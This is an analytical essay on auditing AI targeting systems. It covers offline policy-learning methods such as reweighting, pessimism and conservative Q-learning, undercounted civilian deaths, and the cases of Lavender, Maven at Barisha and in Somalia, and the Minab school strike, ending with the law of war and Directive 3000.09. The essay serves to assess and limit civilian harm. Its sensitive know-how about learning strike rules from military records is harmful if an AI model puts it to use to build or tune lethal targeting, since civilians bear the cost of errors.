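### Reasons that nobody recorded

The 17.8% also depends on an assumption about why commanders struck some lorries and not others. Suppose they struck the 40 lorries near houses because a drone operator could see that the street was empty, and nobody wrote that down. The 30% death rate among those strikes would then be a poor guide to what would happen if the other 360 lorries were struck, because those may have stood in crowded streets.

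If we assume nothing about the commanders' reasons, between 12 and 372 of the 400 strikes near houses would kill civilians. For the whole rule, the range is 36 to 566 of 900, or 4% to 63%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms. If the decision-maker saw more than the records contain, the data support only a range. A single estimate requires both overlap and past selection that does not depend on the outcome once the recorded facts are known.

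A reviewer can at least ask what information commanders had that the records leave out, such as live video, radio traffic or a phone call from an informant.

Even if the assumptions hold, large weights make the estimate imprecise, as they did with the desert images. Twelve deadly strikes near houses account for 120 of the 160 in the reweighted total. The exact 95% interval for 12 in 40 runs from about 17% to 47%, so those 120 could be from 66 to 186. In Jiang and Xie's general bound for one decision, the margin of error grows with the square root of the largest weight, here 10.

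Companies that run recommendation systems can keep the weights small by choosing a few actions at random, but a military force can't strike lorries at random to collect better data. If its commanders followed a fixed rule, they treated all vehicles with the same recorded facts alike, which leaves no variation to reweight. The past chances in the table are also estimates, and some of the theorems below require exact values.

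### Subtracting a penalty where records are thin

Developers may also want to learn a new rule from the records. The obvious method is to estimate the result of each action and choose the best, but an action with few records can look best by luck. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that this can mislead a learner even when it has only one decision to make. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns to choose actions that earn a high score.)

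Their remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract a penalty from each estimate, with larger penalties where there are fewer data. Suppose a strike scores 1 if it kills no civilian and 0 if it does, and the commander sets the score for withholding at 0.9. Striking is then worthwhile only if fewer than 10% of such strikes kill civilians. The penalty used below is the distance from the estimated score to the lower end of its exact 95% confidence interval.

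| Action | Strikes | Killed civilians | Estimated score | Penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a vehicle with a mounted gun | 180 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Strike a motorcycle at night | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Withhold | – | – | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Motorcycles are the best targets in the table when ranked by the estimates alone, but after the penalty is applied, the rule selects only the vehicles with guns.

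The guarantee follows in a few steps. Write R(a) for the true score of an action, R̂(a) for its estimate and Γ(a) for its penalty. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. Let â be the action that the rule chooses and a* the one that is truly best. Then

R(â) ≥ R̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ R̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ R(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The middle step holds because â has the highest score after the penalty. The rule therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, and having little data about bad actions does not increase this bound. For a sequence of decisions, the loss is at most twice the sum of the expected penalties along the best rule's path.

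If withholding is best, its penalty is zero, so the rule never chooses a strike that is worse. This result depends on the commander's score for withholding and on the intervals containing the true death rates.

The theorem of Jin and colleagues holds without overlap, but the result is useful only with it, because the bound becomes large wherever the best action is rare in the records. The theorem does assume what they call compliance, which means that, given the recorded situation and action, recorded outcomes follow the same probabilities as real ones. Failing to record the empty street or a death violates this assumption.

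*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends pessimism to criteria other than the average outcome. Two rules might kill the same number of civilians on average, while one occasionally hits a full bus. A force that cares about the difference could judge each rule by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. Errors in the estimated distribution of outcomes can then count up to 20 times as much as they do for an ordinary average. The paper's guarantee on the learned rule needs overlap only for the best rule, but it requires knowing the exact probabilities with which past decision-makers chose each action.

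### Several decisions in a row

A drone crew may follow a vehicle, wait, call for a second sensor and only then engage. Inverse probability weighting multiplies the weights for each decision in such a sequence. If each past choice was a coin toss between two actions, the weight on a record that matches a fixed rule doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 after ten. Jiang and Xie call this growth the curse of horizon.

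Other methods avoid the multiplication by estimating the total score to expect after taking each action in each situation, called its value. These estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the records, because no recorded outcome corrects them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes an adjustment to training, meant to prevent this, that lowers the values of actions the learned rule favours and raises the values of actions in the records. If the adjustment is strong enough, the estimated value of the rule is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The proof assumes that past decision-makers had some chance of taking every action in every recorded situation.

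Kumar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and video games. On records that mixed expert and random control of three robots, it scored between 91 and 111 on a normalised scale, and no competing method scored above 53. The software could detect whenever a simulated robot fell over, so these tests involved no hidden outcomes.

Theory published since then limits what such methods can promise. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider developers with two advantages:

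- **Coverage:** no situation and action that any rule could reach is more than 16 times as common under that rule as in the records.
- **A correct candidate:** the developers have a short list of possible value functions, and the correct one is on it.

Even so, every algorithm has some problems on which it does badly unless the number of records grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations. Ignoring constants, a billion situations would need about a thousand records, and 10¹⁸ would need about a million. When the situations are images, their number has no practical limit. The difficulty arises because the records include situations that no decision rule would reach, which make it harder to learn how one situation leads to another. A second theorem gives a similar result for records produced by real decision rules.

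The first bound applies to chains of as few as three decisions but not to a single choice between engaging and withholding, so the reviewer needs to know whether a vendor's system makes a chain of decisions or a single choice.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) places a stronger condition on the list of candidates but requires the records to cover only the best rule. This isn't enough either. In the paper's example, the list has only four candidates, and developers may still be unable to tell which rule is safe to use. Learning becomes possible with further structure, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best. The number of records needed can grow as 1/Δ², where Δ is that gap. The paper also gives the first analysis of how many records conservative Q-learning needs when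 there are too many situations to list in a table.

| Result | Overlap | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Past commanders sometimes did whatever the proposed rule would do | Known past probabilities, no unrecorded reasons |
| Jin and colleagues | None required, but the bound is small only where the best rule's actions are common | Correctly recorded outcomes |
| Wan and colleagues | Past commanders sometimes did whatever the best rule would do | Known past probabilities, one decision at a time |
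| Kumar and colleagues | Every action had some chance in every recorded situation | A strong enough adjustment |
| Foster and colleagues | Covering everything reachable is not enough | A correct candidate on the list, chains of decisions |
| Liu, Snyder and Wei | Covering the best rule is not enough | A stronger condition on the list, chains of decisions |

### Conservative means close to past practice

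A commander who hears that a targeting rule is "conservative" may expect it to hold fire when in doubt. Conservative Q-learning does something different. Kumar and colleagues prove that it chooses the rule with the highest recorded score minus a penalty for departing from past practice. If past commanders struck a share b of some kind of vehicle and the learned rule strikes a share s, the penalty for one decision is

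s²/b + (1 − s)²/(1 − b) − 1

multiplied by a weight that the developers choose. The penalty is zero when s equals b, and it treats restraint and aggression alike.

Among lorries near houses, 30% of strikes killed civilians. A strike there scores 0.7 on average and withholding scores 0.9, so withholding is the better choice according to the records. The table shows how the learned rule depends on past practice when the weight is 0.05 and nothing else changes.

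| Past share struck | Penalty for always striking | Penalty for never striking | Share the learned rule strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 72% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 | 97% |

The death rate is 30% in every row, but the learned rule follows the force's past practice. It never strikes these lorries if the records show restraint, and it keeps striking nearly all of them if the force did so before. Reducing the weight to 0.01 helps in the third row, which falls to 0%, but the last row is still at 89%. The reviewer should therefore ask for both the weight and the share of past cases of each kind in which the force struck.

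The method's safety guarantee also uses past practice as its baseline. With high probability, the learned rule scores no more than a stated amount below that baseline. If one in five past strikes killed civilians, a rule whose strikes kill civilians at the same rate satisfies the guarantee.

Experiments with simulated robots suggest the same. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed records of expert and random control in different proportions, and conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share grew. Wan and colleagues note that their own method similarly favours rules that stay close to past behaviour, because it assumes the worst possible outcome wherever records are missing.

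The penalty of Jin and colleagues doesn't refer directly to past practice, and it favours restraint when withholding has a fixed score. But a force may prefer to estimate that score from what spared vehicles went on to do. If past commanders spared very few vehicles, the data on withholding are thin, so withholding gets the large penalty. Protection against this has to come from outside the records, for example from a fixed score for withholding or from worst-case reasoning about cases the records don't cover.

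### Deaths missing from the records

All of these methods assume the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose 12 of the 40 strikes near houses killed civilians, as before, but the force recorded none of those deaths. The estimated death rate would be zero, and the upper end of the exact interval only 8.8%, so even after the penalty a strike would score 0.91, better than withholding. The pessimistic rule would strike every lorry near houses, and about 30% of those strikes would kill civilians. More records with the same omission would shrink the penalty without correcting the estimate.

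The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of 103 air strikes, every one they could identify from the period of ISIS control in three parts of Nineveh province: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They went from house to house, interviewed hundreds of witnesses and survivors, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS use, and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes. They excluded damage from ground combat, and checked each reported death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

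About one strike in five had killed civilians. The Iraqi air force had carried out some of the 103 strikes, so the reporters gave all the coordinates to analysts at the US-led coalition's air base in Qatar, who compared them with the coalition's strike log.

| Strikes in the sample | Number | Killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
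| Within 600 metres of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |

The coalition reported that 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. The rate on the ground was 31 times as high, or about one in five.

The coalition's position was that it had better information than its critics. Two months before the survey appeared, its former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, had argued that reports of civilian deaths were vastly inflated and often relied on questionable sources. A spokesman for US Central Command told the reporters that this was "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history". More than a month before publication, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition names, photographs and contact details for the deaths near its logged strikes. They received no answer on any of them. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) reported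 that the coalition had still made no public comment three weeks after publication. (Airwars is a London organisation that monitors civilian deaths from air strikes.)

Part of the 31-fold difference could reflect location, because it compares three built-up areas with the whole of Iraq, where many strikes may have hit open country. The sample is also small. With 6 deadly strikes in 30, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%, though even 8% is 12 times the coalition's rate.

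Other features of the survey probably made its count too low. It left out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians, and it stopped before December 2016, when a rule change let more ground commanders call in strikes. Gopal told Airwars that the coalition had better informants in this region than in Anbar province, and that the sample didn't include children of ISIS members whose families had fled.

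A comparison within the sample doesn't depend on how dangerous the three areas were. According to Khan, the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 civilian deaths that she and Gopal found across the 103 strikes. If the 15 deadly strikes within 600 metres of a logged strike were a random sample of the coalition's deadly strikes, and the coalition had acknowledged none of the 15, then it acknowledged at most about 18% of its deadly strikes, with 95% confidence. The true number of deadly strikes would be at least five and a half times the acknowledged number, which is a weaker claim than 31 times.

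### How the deaths went missing

The errors weren't random, so they wouldn't average out in a larger set of records. The coalition's own crews and analysts reported most of the deaths it acknowledged, and they might see a civilian car enter the picture just before impact. Video from above is much less likely to show a family asleep indoors. Deaths in houses are therefore the most likely to be missing, and a rule learned from the records would underestimate the danger most in houses.

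Some strikes were missing from the log too. The nearest logged strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. A spokesman said a similar gap at the town's bridge arose because aircraft had hit several targets within an hour and the log included only one.

In other cases the log included the strike but gave the wrong result. The coalition counted four members of the Razzo family, killed at home in Mosul in 2015, as ISIS losses. Within weeks, an internal assessment found the report of civilian deaths credible, but the coalition left the deaths out of its public total for more than a year, an omission it called an administrative oversight. In a 2021 article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Khan reported that US special operations forces had recorded 85 fighters killed at Tokhar in Syria when they had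 actually hit houses.

The Razzo case also suggests that a force's internal files can be better than its public count. A vendor that trained a model on strike records should say whether it used the internal files or the public count.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* treats wrong measurements and missing outcomes as separate problems with separate corrections. Reweighting addresses only the missing outcomes. Correcting wrong measurements requires investigators to visit the sites of a random sample of strikes, including those the force recorded as harmless. If they visited 100 strikes recorded as harmless and found that 12 had killed civilians, the true share that killed civilians among all strikes recorded as harmless could be as high as about 19%.

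The coalition didn't routinely send investigators, citing access and security. Khan and Gopal could investigate only after ISIS had lost the territory. Records from a current campaign will usually lack such a check when a commander wants to learn from them.

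## Civilian deaths and the assumptions that failed

Counts of civilian deaths seldom show why a force mistook civilians for a target. Investigators have to find the step that failed, which may not have been the classification. According to unnamed officers, Israel's Lavender system in Gaza had loose labels, a shifting threshold and hurried human checks. When US helicopters attacked three farm workers at Barisha, Syria, in 2019, the software seems to have been right about what it detected. The US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 probably resulted from an outdated database entry, and nobody has shown that a learned classifier made the mistake.

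### Lavender

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts Yuval Abraham reported in *"Lavender"* (2024) for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. They said that the army relied heavily on the system in the first weeks of the war, and that the system, at its peak, had marked 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Like the US SKYNET programme, Lavender used records to score a whole population.

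The Israeli military denied that Lavender is a list of people to attack. It also told +972 that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The following description of Lavender's errors therefore relies on the officers' accounts, which the military disputes.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the system. This was a better test than the desert classifier's in one respect, because the sample came from the field, so the result didn't depend on any assumption about how Gaza differed from the training data.

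The 10% error rate is a share of flagged people, because the staff sampled only from that group. Among 37,000 flags, it would mean about 3,700 wrong names. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million residents, so the same errors would give a false-positive rate below 0.2%. A developer could truthfully report either number. The miss rate is unknown, because the sample included none of the militants the system failed to flag.

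Sampling error matters less than one might expect. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 7% to 14%, or 2,500 to 5,200 names.

What the staff counted as correct matters more. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and put civil defence workers in the training data. Such workers, who include rescue crews, are normally civilians under the law of war. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they counted a flagged rescue worker as a success. Let u be the share of people they judged correct who were not lawful targets. If their other judgements were right, the civilian share of flags was

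c = 10% + 90% × u

For u = 20%, which is a guess, c is 28%, or more than 10,000 people.

The threshold also changed. The officers said that the number of people marked depended on where the army set it, and that a broader definition of a militant added police officers and civil defence staff. The 10% figure applies only to the setting in use when the staff drew their sample. Suppose 5% of the 15,000 highest-scoring people were wrongly marked, and 30% of the next 22,000. Extending the list from 15,000 names to 37,000 would raise the share of wrong names from 5% to about 20%, with no change to the model.

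One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. This is concept shift, because the phone's number and history stay the same but the person carrying it is now a civilian. War probably makes such handovers more common, because people flee, lose their phones and share the ones that still work. An error rate measured in the second week of the war could therefore have been too low by the tenth, even if the threshold stayed the same.

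A careful reviewer might have caught some of these mistakes. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours. This check would catch cases where a militant's phone now belonged to a woman, but not cases where it belonged to his brother or where the man was a rescue worker. Because it would detect almost none of those latter mistakes, an error bound for the whole process could hardly be lower than the bound for the classifier alone. The military described an independent examination, which contradicts the officer's account, although practice may have differed between units or changed over time.

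Many of the civilians who died in these strikes would have died even if the classifier had made no errors. The officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it targeted, and that it often bombed these men at home with their families. The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 that an order issued at the start of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This supports the officers' account of the rules, but not their figure for Lavender's accuracy.

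A later disclosure also doesn't measure Lavender's error. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that, as of May, an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had by then counted about 53,000 dead, so the named militants made up 17% of the total. The military said the figures were incorrect. Even if they are right, the other 83% includes families living with people whom the army had identified correctly, people near other targets, and any militants whose names the army didn't know.

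### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from a day's work at an olive press when US helicopters attacked their vehicle. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

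*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars with The Intercept, draws on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven to describe the software's role. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

The strike and Barakat's injuries are well documented, but Maven's role became public only through Manson's reporting in 2026. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened another review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Whether the men were civilians therefore remains officially in dispute, although Barakat's account of their evening is detailed.

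If Manson's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating its passengers as combatants. Detecting a vehicle is hardly any evidence that the people in it are combatants.

Suppose the software detects 95% of vehicles regardless of who is inside. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a detection doesn't change the odds that a vehicle is carrying fighters. If 1 in 20 vehicles on that road carried fighters, then so did 1 in 20 of the vehicles Maven detected. The commander must have had some other reason to treat the vehicle as hostile, perhaps its closeness to the raid, and the error rate of that inference needed to be estimated separately.

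A bound on Maven's detection error could have held that night without helping the three men. The failed assumption was that the software's label provided the information the commander needed.

Better detection can raise the number of civilian deaths if commanders are poor at judging who is inside a vehicle. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles pass near a series of raids, observers notice 50 of them, and commanders wrongly attack 4% of those, or two vehicles. If software raises the number noticed to 95 and the commanders judge no better than before, they would attack 3.8 on average. Earlier detection could also reduce deaths, because it might give a commander more time to look or reveal civilians near a target whom nobody had seen. Which effect is larger depends on how the force uses the extra detections, so a test of the detector alone can't show whether it will reduce civilian deaths.

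### Before and after Maven in Somalia

The US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, but Kraus reported that more than half of its early detections there were wrong. Training on footage from the same country evidently didn't guarantee a low error rate.

Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The lack of evidence is a good reason to reject claims that Maven saved lives there. The rise in harm is much weaker evidence that Maven caused deaths, because other things had also changed.

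In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly lifted Obama-era limits on strikes in parts of Somalia by designating them "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). Amnesty International concluded that the looser rules had allowed misidentifications that led to fatal attacks, according to an earlier Intercept article (2019). US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, rejected all of Amnesty's findings. If Amnesty was right, deaths would probably have risen in 2018 even without new software.

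An analyst could try to remove the effect of the rules by comparing only the nine months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the nine months after it. But few strikes fall in so short a period. Suppose three strikes killed civilians in the earlier months and six in the later ones. If the true rate hadn't changed, each of the nine would be equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance that six or more fell in the later one is

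(84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 512 = 25%

(These counts are invented to show the difficulty.) A doubling on that scale could easily be due to chance. The analyst would also need the number of strikes in each period, because a force that strikes twice as often may kill twice as many civilians even if its error rate stays the same.

Maven arrived in Iraq and Syria in the same month, shortly after the battles for Mosul and Raqqa had ended. Civilian deaths from US strikes there would probably have fallen afterwards whatever software the analysts used. Dates alone therefore can't show that Maven caused a fall in Iraq and Syria or a rise in Somalia.

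US forces also misidentified people in Somalia before Maven arrived there. In September 2016, more than a year earlier, a US strike killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

The choice of data also affects the answer. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, while the official count was two. Two deaths are too few to show much difference between periods. The official record omitted deaths in Iraq as well, but in Somalia the label itself was sometimes unclear. In one case The Intercept described, the military classed a dead person as a terrorist but apparently hadn't linked them to al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group.

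The largest gap is that outsiders don't know which strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. According to Lawfare, the programme has also been exempt for years from journalists' freedom of information requests. A rare disclosure came in February 2024, after US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reported that Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites. Even with this disclosure, an investigator can't tell whether Maven found a particular building, only confirmed it, or had nothing to do with it.

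An investigator therefore can't tell from the Somalia case which assumption failed without knowing, for individual strikes, what Maven had labelled, at what threshold, and what else the commander knew.

### The school at Minab

At around 11.20 am on 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, while staff were sending children home. US and Israeli air strikes on the country had begun at about 9.45 that morning, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). Airwars (2026) puts the death toll at 157 or more, including at least 123 children, none older than 13. The local prosecutor's final figure was 156, down from an earlier official count of 168.

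The physical evidence points to the United States. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, with smoke already rising near the school. President Trump at first said that Iran was probably responsible. In June he cited an investigation and said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

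The building's change of use is also well documented. It was once part of the naval base next door, but satellite images reviewed by NPR show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Images from 2018 show coloured walls, and images from the months before the strike show playground markings. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation, also describes at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so munitions hit several buildings, including the school.

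In March, unnamed officials briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Investigators had also examined whether an AI model or other data software was to blame. The Times noted that Claude, Anthropic's language model, doesn't directly create targets but works with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest.

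Lawfare reports that Maven's software supported the US war against Iran, but that doesn't show that the software selected the school or labelled it as military. According to the reported findings, the error was in an old entry, and officers who took coordinates from it could have made the same mistake without a learned classifier. If targeting software did use that entry, it would have passed on an error that someone had failed to correct.

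The US government has not formally confirmed any of this. At a congressional hearing in May, Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the incident "correlated" with a US strike and that a fuller investigation was nearly complete. He also referred to "the girl's school that is an active IRGC base". In July the administration had still not accepted blame or released its findings, though an unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site.

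In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). This standard is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, which contradicts Cooper's description. It also found that the US had failed to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. The mission considered this more than negligence because the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The Pentagon had published no findings by then.

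Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch and the UN mission both criticised how the US kept and checked its information, and neither's conclusion depends on whether software misread an image.

The mission reached a similar legal conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Central Command denies launching any strikes into the city that day. While the two sides disagree about who fired, it would be premature to link the strike to a failed assumption about classifiers.

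### A correct match to an outdated label

Minab is an example of concept shift only for a system whose input is the database entry, which gave a place and described it as part of a naval base. The entry stayed the same while the correct label changed from military to civilian. The satellite images did change, with a wall, bright paint and a playground appearing. A classifier using a recent image might have recognised a school, but one using only the entry could not have detected the change. A reviewer should therefore ask which input a system uses before accepting that a change of use was "undetectable".

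The problem can be expressed as a bound. Suppose a force aims at buildings from a stored list. Let r be the share of cases in which its software matches an entry to the wrong building, and q the share of entries whose military label is out of date. If all the labels were right when analysts wrote them, a missile aimed at a civilian building requires at least one of these failures, so

share of aim points on civilian buildings ≤ r + q

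A test of image recognition can bound r but not q, however many images the testers use. At Minab, the missiles seem to have gone where the officers intended, so r was probably not the problem.

To see how q grows, suppose that 1% of listed buildings pass into civilian use each year and nobody reviews the list. After ten years,

q = 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

If r is 0.1%, the bound is 9.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the list. Halving the recognition error would lower the bound by only 0.05 percentage points.

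An average over the whole list can hide a much higher error rate in one part of it. Suppose the list has 10,000 entries, and at most 1% of the current ones go out of date each year. Analysts review 9,000 entries every year but haven't looked at the other 1,000 for ten years. At most about 1.9% of the whole list is then out of date, but if a war begins with strikes on the neglected 1,000, up to 9.6% of those targets could be out of date.

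Something like this may have happened in Iran. The New York Times reported that the president had made Iran's navy a top priority of the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea. If so, the force was drawing targets from a part of its records that analysts had reviewed less often. An audit of the whole database could have correctly found a low average error rate that didn't apply to the first day's targets.

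Most of the methods described earlier would not have flagged the outdated entry. A test that compares field images with training images would have missed an old date in a database because it only checks for changes in the images. A rule that refuses unfamiliar objects would have accepted the entry because it looked like all the others. Conformal prediction would have kept its promised coverage only if the calibration entries had gone out of date as often as the ones in use. Worst-case reasoning could have helped only if somebody had included "this entry is out of date" in the list of theories.

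Adding that theory quickly changes the decision. A 9.6% chance that a ten-year-old entry is wrong equals odds of about 0.106 to 1. If an analyst then sees painted walls and playground markings, and these are 200 times as likely at a school as at a military building, the odds rise to about 21 to 1, or a 95% chance that the building is now civilian. The 200 is an invented number, but barracks seldom have playgrounds. Even before the analyst sees this evidence, a 9.6% chance of hitting a building as full as the Minab school would mean about 15 expected civilian deaths.

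The signs were easier to see in hindsight, because reporters knew which building to examine, while intelligence staff maintain records of a great many. That is a fair defence of an analyst who missed the change in a routine review of the database. It is a weaker defence of firing without another look, because by then the force had narrowed its records to a short list. The compound contained a handful of aim points, and the change had been visible for years.

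Before accepting the desert classifier's error bound, its reviewer would want to know whether the same mistakes could happen in the town. The table matches each case to an assumption and to its counterpart in the town.

| Case | Assumption | What went wrong | State of the evidence | Counterpart in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Test labels match the legal category | Developers counted civil defence workers as militants | An unnamed source; the military denies using AI to identify militants | Whoever labels the town's vehicles may count any army-style lorry as military |
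| Lavender | The threshold in use is the one tested | The army moved the bar | Unnamed officers | A commander lowers the threshold after the desert test |
| Lavender | A record still describes the same person | Militants passed their phones to others | An unnamed officer | The relief agency's former army lorries |
| Lavender | Human review removes the remaining errors | A 20-second check that the target was a man | An unnamed officer; the military says analysts examine each target | Ten seconds for each half-hidden vehicle |
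| Barisha | The software's label answers the commander's question | Maven found a vehicle, and the commander treated its passengers as combatants | Manson's book for Maven's part; the US rejects the claim of harm | A detector reports "lorry", and an operator reads "army lorry" |
| Somalia | Unknown | Harm rose after both looser rules and Maven | No public record of which strikes used Maven | A change in the rules coincides with the classifier's arrival |
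| Minab | Stored labels are up to date | An old entry reportedly still described a school as part of a base | Satellite images of the change; unnamed officials on the entry; US inquiry unpublished | A list of military buildings that nobody has checked for years |

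## Setting conditions of use and checking that they hold

The reviewer now has to decide whether the commander may use the desert classifier in the town, and under what conditions. The law sets some of these conditions, but not an acceptable error rate.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Four of its articles bear on a targeting classifier:

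- **Article 36:** a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- **Article 50:** in case of doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian.
- **Article 52:** in case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object has no military use.
- **Article 57:** planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't.

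The treaty binds more than 170 states, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine, but not the United States, Israel or Iran. Some of its rules also bind those three as customary law. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, counts the duties to attack only military targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm among these rules (*Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Lieber Institute, 2025).

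States disagree more about the presumption of civilian status. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that Article 50 applies only in cases of "substantial doubt". In its law of war manual, the Pentagon once denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but since July 2023 it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

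None of these rules specifies a percentage. Trumbull notes that the law requires reasonable, good-faith judgements based on what attackers know or reasonably should know, but does not require certainty. Test results are part of what a commander should know. Even if the error rates in the town were the same as in the desert, two in three vehicles flagged there would be civilian, so a flag alone can hardly remove the doubt.

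### Directive 3000.09

US policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so a reviewer should check whether a new text has replaced the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). That version has these requirements:

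- Realistic tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the system works as expected, including against opponents who adapt.
- The system must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- An autonomous weapon needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.
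- Before fielding, the force must have a way to detect changes in the environment, the data or the use that could cause failures.

The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't state any. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. In an annotated copy from CNAS (2023), another think tank, Paul Scharre points out that the previous version required tests to "ensure" these results, which is a stricter standard. The new wording, "sufficient confidence", is more realistic because no finite test can ensure them. But without a number, officials could accept either an exact 95% confidence limit or a good demonstration as sufficient.

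The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing and monitoring requirements, which are in a separate section.

The rules for the desert classifier depend on its role. If it guides a weapon that chooses its own targets, a move from open desert to a wooded town would probably require new senior approval. If an operator selects every target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval, though the testing section still applies. If the classifier only helps analysts compile a list, the directive may not apply at all, because it covers only weapon systems.

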